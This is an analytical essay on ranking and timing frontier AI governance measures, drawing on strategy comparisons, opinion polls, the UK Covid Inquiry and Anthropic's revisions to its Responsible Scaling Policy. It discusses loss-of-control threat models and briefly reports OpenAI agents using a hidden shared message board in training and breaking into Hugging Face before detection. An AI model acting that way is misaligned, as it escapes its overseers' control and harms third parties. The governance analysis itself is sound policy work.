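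A complete ranking requires deciding how much benefit is worth giving up to remove one percentage point of risk. Moving from unrestricted development to licensing gives up 10 units of benefit and removes five points, or 2 units a point. Moving from licensing to the well-monitored halt gives up 60 units and removes three points, or 20 units a point. Leaving intrusiveness aside, someone willing to give up less than 2 units a point should prefer unrestricted development, someone willing to give up between 2 and 20 should prefer licensing, and someone willing to give up more should prefer the halt. The right rate can't be worked out from the table. Dawson doubted that the Nuffield rungs were in the right order even for people who care only about freedom, and a ranking of the AI options has to account for at least risk and benefit as well.

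### What the published comparisons depend on

No published work seems to have ranked frontier AI measures on the Nuffield ladder. The closest is the necessity test for safety evaluations, which applies the same principle to a much narrower choice. But several writers have compared broad strategies for governing AI, and their comparisons show what a ranking would depend on.

Barnett and Scher compare four ways the world might respond to advanced AI, rating each on four risks. One is the Off Switch followed by a halt. In the US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide. Light-Touch resembles the present, with companies in the lead and little government intervention. Under the Threat of Sabotage, countries hold each other back by threatening to wreck any rival project that gets too far ahead.

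| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in of a bad regime or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

On these ratings, the halt dominates the other three options, and the Threat of Sabotage dominates the National Project. Only Light-Touch is hard to place, because it is worse than the National Project and the Threat of Sabotage on misuse but better than both on war.

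This is much closer to a single order than the invented example, but it covers only risk. Barnett and Scher list slow AI benefits as a drawback of a halt and fast economic benefit as an advantage of Light-Touch, so the halt no longer dominates Light-Touch once benefits count. They also say a halt would be difficult to implement, and their ratings apply to a halt backed by an Off Switch, not to one that countries can secretly break.

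The ratings are the judgement of two researchers at an institute that regards human extinction as the likely result of building superintelligence soon. The halt's lead does not depend on that view, because if every scenario had a low rating for loss of control, the halt would still be at least as good as the others on each remaining risk. But a reader who shared Bostrom's fear of totalitarian enforcement might raise the halt's rating for lock-in from "Mid" to "High", and the halt would then no longer dominate Light-Touch or the Threat of Sabotage.

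Barnett and Scher name a 2024 analysis of three global strategies as one of the two earlier works most similar to their own. Under cooperative development, national and international rules keep trustworthy developers ahead and spread defensive technology. Under strategic advantage, the United States and its allies race to build powerful AI under state control. Under a global moratorium, governments slow or stop frontier development above a certain level of capability.

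In that analysis, the best strategy depends on how hard it is to make AI pursue the goals people intend (the alignment problem) and how soon AI can fully replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. Cooperative development is the default because it carries the fewest risks of its own, and with enough time it is the best strategy however hard alignment is. If alignment is very hard, a moratorium is the only workable strategy unless there is plenty of time, since it makes no difference who wins a race to build something nobody can control. A moratorium also becomes more attractive when time is extremely short, even if alignment is easier. Racing for an advantage looks best when time is fairly short and alignment is easy or moderately hard.

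The analysts assume that their readers initially like all three strategies about equally, which they admit is unrealistic. They also treat all three as feasible, though they rank a moratorium as the hardest to bring about. Their map therefore shows which way each fact should shift someone's preferences, but not which strategy that person should end up preferring. It still makes a single ladder look unlikely, because nobody has measured how hard alignment is, and two careful people who disagree about it will rank regulation and a moratorium in opposite orders.

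Curl and Rozenshtein arrange measures by where they act in the AI supply chain, which they divide into seven stages: chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, businesses that deploy AI, supporting platforms and users. They argue that measures nearer the start are blunter. A limit on chips restricts what AI can do without anyone having to monitor how people use it, so it also stops harmless uses. A rule for deployers can forbid one use without affecting others, but someone then has to monitor how people use AI, which is difficult on a large scale.

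Curl and Rozenshtein think the right stage at which to regulate AI depends on how much context it takes to recognise the harm. They think few harms are recognisable without context, because the same skill can produce a fraudulent email or an ordinary advertisement, and detailed knowledge of viruses can help with a vaccine or a weapon. They don't treat the stages as a ladder with rules for users at the bottom and limits on chips at the top.

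The two main worries about frontier AI fall on different sides of this line. Whether a request about viruses is dangerous depends on who is asking and why, which a deployer can find out more easily than a chip maker. Loss of control needs no malicious user and can happen before release, as with OpenAI's agents, so a rule for deployers would come too late. Curl and Rozenshtein also note that control over computing infrastructure becomes more valuable when courts cannot reach the culprit, as with autonomous AI systems. So the mildest measure that works against misuse may do nothing about loss of control, and each danger needs its own ranking.

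### Whether stricter measures lose public support

The 2007 working party also offered the ladder as a rough guide to what the public would accept. If support falls steadily as measures get stricter, ranking the AI options by acceptability might put them in a single order, which the other criteria don't do.

In public health, support for policies generally falls as they become more intrusive, with large exceptions. *Public acceptability of government intervention to change health-related behaviours* (Diepeveen, Ling and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 200 studies of attitudes to policies on smoking, alcohol, diet and exercise. It sorted the policies into three groups based on the Nuffield ladder: providing information, guiding choice through incentives or disincentives, and restricting or eliminating choice. The most popular measures were often the least effective. In one poll, 82% supported labels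 on alcoholic drinks, though there was no evidence that labels reduced drinking, and 45% supported a minimum price, for which there was good evidence.

Yet 99 of the 105 studies that measured absolute support found a majority for some form of intervention. Strict rules were more popular when they targeted businesses rather than individuals, or restricted things people didn't do themselves. Non-smokers, for example, supported tobacco control more than smokers did. Support for smoking bans rose after governments introduced them, most of all among smokers, but support for some alcohol controls fell over the years.

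The review is a limited guide because nearly half of the studies came from the United States, the questions varied widely, and only ten studies were experiments. It still suggests a difference between AI and alcohol pricing. Most AI measures apply to a few companies, and hardly anyone trains frontier models, so support should fall much less steeply as AI measures become more intrusive than it does for alcohol prices.

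Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, in which 64% took that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. A quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) put the figure at 63% in February, before the summer's break-ins, so those incidents may have changed few minds. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) put it lower, at half of voters, in mid-September.

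Worry about the pace doesn't show which measures people would accept, and polls on particular measures give a confusing picture if read side by side:

- 74% of voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026).
- 59% of Americans want strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, against 25% who want minimal regulation to promote innovation, in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*.
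- 68% of voters back a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026).

It would be odd if more people wanted a pause and a ban than wanted strict regulation, so the difference more likely comes from how the questions were worded. The Rutgers question set regulation against innovation, while a question about a bill may mention no downside. Ten-point differences between polls like these are weak evidence about strictness.

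A survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025) is a fairer test because the same people answered questions about two levels of strictness. Nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved it safe. Support fell by around ten points, compared with a 37-point drop from drink labels to minimum prices, and a majority still supported the stricter measure. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, but a bias towards strict measures would probably have raised both figures.

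Support may drop further along the order, between a slowdown and a complete stop. The headline finding of *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News poll from September 2026, was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. That is hard to reconcile with majorities for a pause "until safety is proven", unless people expect proof quickly. If proof took decades, as Barnett and Scher think it might, such a pause would be the stop that people reject.

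The polls so far also cover restrictions whose effects few people have felt. A halt to frontier training takes away products that don't exist yet, so people are likely to see it more as non-smokers see a smoking ban. Chatbot users would notice a rule that made today's products slower or more expensive, much as drinkers notice a minimum price for alcohol. More people might therefore support stopping five companies from training larger models than accept a small restriction on their own use, and the order of support would then be the reverse of the order of intrusiveness.

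Who runs a measure seems to matter as well as how strict it is. In the survey for the Future of Life Institute, people's first choices for deciding how advanced AI develops were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies. The companies themselves came fourth. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, which may be why a "bipartisan" agency does so well. The Nuffield ladder leaves this out, so licensing by a trusted body is on the same rung as licensing by a distrusted one, though the public might accept the first and oppose the second.

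All of these polls are American, while an international halt would need support in China too. Diepeveen and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of people in China, but only 46% in the United States, supported measures that partly restricted unhealthy behaviour or made it more expensive. Each country would probably need its own ranking by acceptability, revised once people had lived with a measure for a while.

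## When to move to a stricter measure

Officials who agreed on a ranking of AI measures would still have to decide when to move from one to the next. On Upshur's step-by-step reading, they try the milder measure first and move to a stricter one only once it has failed. That works for seat belts because, although people die when a campaign fails, Parliament can still pass a law the following year. If a mild AI measure failed because a system escaped human control, officials might have no chance to try a stricter one.

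Officials can avoid this by choosing on the basis of forecasts, as Gostin's reading allows. But forecasts about AI are poor, so officials who act on them will sometimes restrict people unnecessarily. If they wait for better evidence, it may come too late. Governments faced the same choice about Covid-19 in early 2020, and a public inquiry has since examined how they handled it.

### What the Covid inquiry found about timing

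The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published *Module 2 Report*, on political decisions in the pandemic, on 20 November 2025. The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, summed up the response of the country's four governments as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 a lost month. On 16 March the UK government advised people to isolate if they were ill and to keep their distance from others, and on 23 March it imposed a lockdown. Hallett concluded that if the milder restrictions had come earlier, when there were fewer cases, the lockdown might have been shorter, and conceivably unnecessary. At the least, ministers would have had time to see how well the restrictions worked. In her view, they had to lock down by late March only because they had failed to act sooner.

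She also found that the lockdown itself came too late. Modelling suggests that imposing it a week earlier would have cut deaths in England in the first wave, up to 1 July 2020, by 48%, or about 23,000. Hallett wants governments to act quickly so that they can avoid lockdowns.

Mild measures can therefore stop being enough while officials are still deciding. If infections doubled every three days, for example, giving the same advice a week earlier would mean giving it when there were only about a fifth as many infections. A measure's effectiveness, E in the selection rule, depends on when it is introduced as well as how it is designed, and after a delay only the strictest measure may be above the threshold.

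The same thing happened that autumn, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*. A short "circuit breaker" lockdown in England in late September or early October could have shortened, or possibly prevented, the national lockdown that began on 5 November. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, and began its two-week "firebreak" on 23 October. In Scotland, ministers quickly imposed strict rules on particular areas, cases grew more slowly, and the country avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn.

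An article in UnHerd (2025) accused the Inquiry of refusing to consider peer-reviewed research on how lockdowns affected mortality. The figure of 23,000 depends on a model of something that never happened, so it would be too high if lockdowns prevented fewer deaths than the modellers assumed. The comparison between Scotland and England doesn't depend on that model, but the two countries differed in more than the timing of their rules. The Inquiry's more modest claim, that the same restrictions do more when cases are few, is much less likely to be wrong.

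AI officials would have a harder task for two reasons. Health officials could count cases, however badly at first, but nobody has a similar measure of the danger of losing control of AI. The British governments also got a second chance in the autumn, though they wasted much of it, and AI officials might not get one.

### A rule for acting early

A simple rule shows what the decision depends on:

Act early if (q − b) × L is greater than C.

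Here q is the chance that catastrophe comes before a clear warning, and b is the chance that acting early causes a catastrophe, a form of backfire risk. L is the loss from a catastrophe, and C is the burden of acting early, including lost freedom and delayed benefits.

As an invented example, suppose L is 1,000, C is 1 and q is 0.5%. If b is 0.2%, acting early reduces the expected loss by 3 at a cost of 1, so it is worth doing. If b is 0.45%, it reduces the expected loss by only 0.5, so it isn't. The decision depends on a difference of a quarter of a percentage point in b, which nobody could measure.

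A larger loss doesn't settle the matter either. If L were a million, acting early would be worthwhile by 500 to 1, even with b at 0.45%. But if b were larger than q, acting would make the catastrophe more likely, so no loss would be large enough to justify it. For someone who thinks AI could kill everyone, the cost of acting therefore hardly matters, and the dispute is largely about q and b.

The rule favors early action by assuming that it prevents every catastrophe that would have come without warning. If it prevented only half of them, the gain in the first example would fall from 3 to 0.5, and waiting would be better. But the rule also undervalues early action by counting only catastrophes that come before a clear warning. In February 2020 the warning signs were there and governments still reacted too slowly, so q should also include catastrophes that follow a warning nobody acts on in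 time.

Early action will also usually look like a mistake afterwards. If q is 0.5%, then in 199 cases out of 200 no catastrophe would have come without warning, so critics could call the restriction pointless. A government that expects this criticism has a reason to wait even when it should act under the rule.

The events of summer 2026 bear on q, though they don't settle it. During training, OpenAI's models had access for months to what amounted to a shared message board. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the company detected this only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Developers can evidently miss an important sign for a long time. But the break-in was itself a warning that came well before any catastrophe, and it led to repairs and a pause at OpenAI. Nobody knows whether a more capable system would be as easy to catch.

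### Preparing to act

A government that doesn't know q or b can prepare for stricter rules without imposing them yet. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate well later. Governments would require companies to report on their models, protect whistleblowers, pay for independent testing, share information with allies and hire experts. Winter and Bullock call the approach radical because they would spend almost unlimited public money on it. They argue that if AI might change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, a programme is worth its price even if it has only a 5% chance of helping.

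One objection to adopting strict rules now is that governments have a poor record of predicting technology. American legislators passed a law on home taping in 1992, for example, and the personal computer soon made it mostly obsolete. A vetoed Californian bill would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its leading system. Rules also tend to stay in place once people have adapted to them. Winter and Bullock prefer to let an agency update definitions, although they accept that this gives unelected officials more power.

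They think the rule's b is considerable for strict measures, because they expect authoritarian states to carry on regardless and think AI might itself prevent other catastrophes. Their own measures have a b close to zero and a small C. They estimate that an earlier American reporting proposal would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

That is a strong argument for the preparations, and people who want a halt can accept it too. It is a weaker argument for doing nothing else. Winter and Bullock say building institutions takes years, and they expect strict rules to become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. But they wrote in April 2026, and by September Amodei feared a disastrous attack by AI agents within 6 to 12 months. If he was right, governments that only prepare will not be ready in time. Preparing reduces the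 delay between a warning and a response, but it does nothing about a catastrophe that comes without warning.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) wants governments to prepare for a more drastic measure, a slowdown in AI development, by building "the brakes" before anyone knows whether they will be needed. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in his own name. He argues that AI safety depends on how fast safety methods improve, how well people can assess the risk, and whether they can hold back AI's capabilities when safety requires it. In his view, someone who accepts that survival might require a slowdown but opposes every means of imposing one is in effect planning to die if survival does require one.

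His brakes are much like Barnett and Scher's Off Switch, but he is more worried about how they could go wrong. As algorithms improve, any computing power that escapes the controls becomes more dangerous. He also separates stopping development ("red-lighting") from approving the next step once it is safe ("green-lighting"). Approval is harder to arrange between rival countries, because inspectors may need to see algorithms that each country wants to keep secret. Like Bostrom, he worries about concentrated power.

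Winter and Bullock mostly want governments to know more, while Carlsmith also wants them to be able to stop development. That ability has a larger b because someone could misuse it, but it is the one that would matter if a warning came late.

### Commitments that trigger at a set level

A government or company can also decide in advance what it will do when a model reaches a certain capability. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, described such "if-then commitments" in an earlier report. If a model can do X, its developer must have safeguards Y, and will delay the model until those safeguards are ready. The commitment places little burden on developers while models are weak, and people can accept it even if they disagree about when AI will become dangerous.

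The trigger has to come well before the danger, because testing and responding take time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a capability becomes dangerous at a score of 80 and that the score doubles every four months. If researchers need six months to measure the capability and officials need six more to act, the score will rise eightfold before a limit starts, so the trigger has to be set at 10. If preparation cuts the total delay to four months, the trigger can be set at 40. The preparations that Winter and Bullock recommend would therefore let governments restrict developers later and still be in time.

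Anthropic made the best-known commitment of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy linked levels of capability to sets of safeguards, and promised not to train or deploy a model that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It partly worked, in that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and in May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter protections against the theft of its models and their misuse for chemical and biological weapons.

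On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause on its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason. If one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

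Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons that apply to any trigger. The company had expected to know when a model crossed a threshold, but it found a "zone of ambiguity" instead. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had moved slowly, and a company could not put some of the safeguards planned for later levels in place alone. For instance, security that could stop the most capable states from stealing a model would probably need help from national security agencies.

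Anthropic's record shows how a trigger comes under pressure as a model gets close to it. One of the company's thresholds was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If the company developed such a model, it would have to make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a much higher one, an AI that could fit two years of past progress into one year.

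Critics took the change as proof that the promise had been empty. In the comments on Karnofsky's post on the forum LessWrong, one person said that Anthropic's employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Another objected that a company has not committed to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. According to Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of a halt, wrote that he had never believed in the policy, though a reader asked where he had said so in advance.

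Karnofsky (2026) replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that its text had allowed for competitors who did not follow similar rules. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this. He had hoped that if-then commitments would lead to regulation, but thought there had been far less political will than that required.

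The first version, however, let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI. The second version broadened the exception. Williams and Freund reacted badly to the change at first but became more positive. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have led to a pause. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better for the company to be honest about this. They still feared that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse.

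An honest weak promise is more useful to a regulator than a strong one that the company will drop, but only the strong one gave outsiders something to hold Anthropic to. Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and it can't yet match them. The first promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it depends on how close the competition is, not on how dangerous the model is. Neither promise applies in a close race between careless companies, which is the most dangerous case.

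Nine months later Anthropic slowed down anyway. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay in January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. The AI Futures Project estimates that the slowdown will do little to delay dangerous AI. But it weakens the claim that a company cannot wait at all, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

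These events suggest that triggers work when the company can afford the response and carry it out alone. A pause meets neither condition, so a body outside the company should set the trigger for one, and that trigger should bind the company's rivals too. Anthropic has moved in this direction. Its February plans included proposals for a "regulatory ladder" of policies that grow stricter as risk increases. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out steps from transparency and independent evaluation to government power to block dangerous deployments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the company would add a framework on the pace of research.

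### A treaty with a trigger, or a halt now

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, with audits and a power to pause, that would apply the same idea to every country. This would address Anthropic's complaint about competitors, but not its complaint about ambiguity. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that tests cannot certify a model as safe. They cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that passes a test of dangerous abilities is not necessarily dangerous, though one that fails is probably safe in that respect. He would design tests that could convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a bioweapon. Anthropic's laboratory trial was slow and inconclusive, so getting convincing results could be hard.

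If the tests remain ambiguous, a regulator who must show that a model is dangerous will let it through, while a developer who must show that it is safe will have to stop. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whom Scholefield and her colleagues cite, put the burden on the developer. That is the better default for harm that cannot be undone, but it amounts to an open-ended pause if nobody can prove safety. A treaty should therefore state what evidence of safety would be enough.

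People who would go straight to a halt think that any trigger would come too late. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to keep superintelligence under control. On that view, a warning a few months before the danger would be of little use. Delay may also make a halt harder to enforce, for the reason Carlsmith gives about algorithms. An effective halt might then become less feasible over time, as avoiding lockdown did in March 2020.

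These are good reasons to think q is high, but they don't change b. If governments stopped the companies they can see before they could find secret projects, less careful developers might gain. An early halt is easier to defend if it is short and governments use it to set up inspections. One of Karnofsky's critics similarly said that a short pause in the past few years would have been useful mainly because it would have made later pauses more likely. Ideally, the critic would have halted progress at about the level of capability they expected AI to reach in early 2027.

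Political will can also change faster than any of these plans assume. In February, Karnofsky saw roughly no appetite for rules that would slow AI immediately. By July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked the government to help make a slowdown possible, and by November Amodei was calling for legal limits on the pace. A government that starts drafting its stricter measure at such a moment may produce a bad law or miss the chance, so it helps to have a draft ready.

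### Relaxing a measure once the danger falls

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that none of the four governments entered the first lockdown with a strategy for leaving it. England lifted most restrictions on 4 July 2020, despite advice that this was high-risk, while the other three nations eased theirs more gradually. In Northern Ireland that autumn, restrictions lapsed for a week before being reimposed, and cases rose by 25%. The governments did better in 2021, when they responded to the Delta variant by delaying planned relaxations so that more people could be vaccinated first.

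Once vaccination offered a milder way to prevent deaths, the stricter measure no longer passed the necessity test. Officials should repeat that test whenever a new option appears or an old one improves. If researchers found a reliable way to detect deception in AI models, for instance, a government could replace a halt with compulsory testing, even if the models were as capable as before.

The early-action rule also works in reverse. With the invented numbers, a restriction with a b of 0.2% remains worthwhile until q falls to 0.3%, where the gain equals the cost. But b and C may rise the longer the restriction lasts, as evasion spreads and people go without the benefits of what it restricts, so it can become unjustified even if the original danger has not fallen. That might be a reason to replace it with a better-designed measure rather than drop it.

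A law that imposes a strict AI measure should specify from the start what evidence would be enough to end it and who decides. The AI Futures Project favours, in principle, letting companies advance when they have a strong safety case, but worries that governments would judge the cases badly. An outside body with published standards would reduce that danger. It would also improve on OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay, which each company can end when it is satisfied with its own progress.

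The Inquiry recommended time limits and regular reports for emergency powers, to give Parliament more control over them. Copying this directly for AI would be risky, because a restriction could expire during a political deadlock while the danger remained. One solution is for the restriction to continue until evidence supports ending it, while the agency that enforces it loses its powers unless legislators renew them every year or so. Neither default is always safe, since the renewal vote could fail or become routine. Holding the vote several months before the deadline would at least leave time to correct a bad decision.

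Officials should relax a measure in stages and wait long enough after each one to see its effect. They can raise a compute cap by a fixed amount, for example, and test the resulting models before the next increase, which also reduces the danger of a sudden leap after a long pause. Officials should relax a measure at a lower level of risk than the level at which they impose it. If a halt began when the estimated risk passed 6% and ended at 5.9%, small errors in the estimate would stop and restart the industry. Waiting for 4% would prevent this. Officials should remove monitoring last, because they would need it to know whether they had relaxed the other measures too soon.
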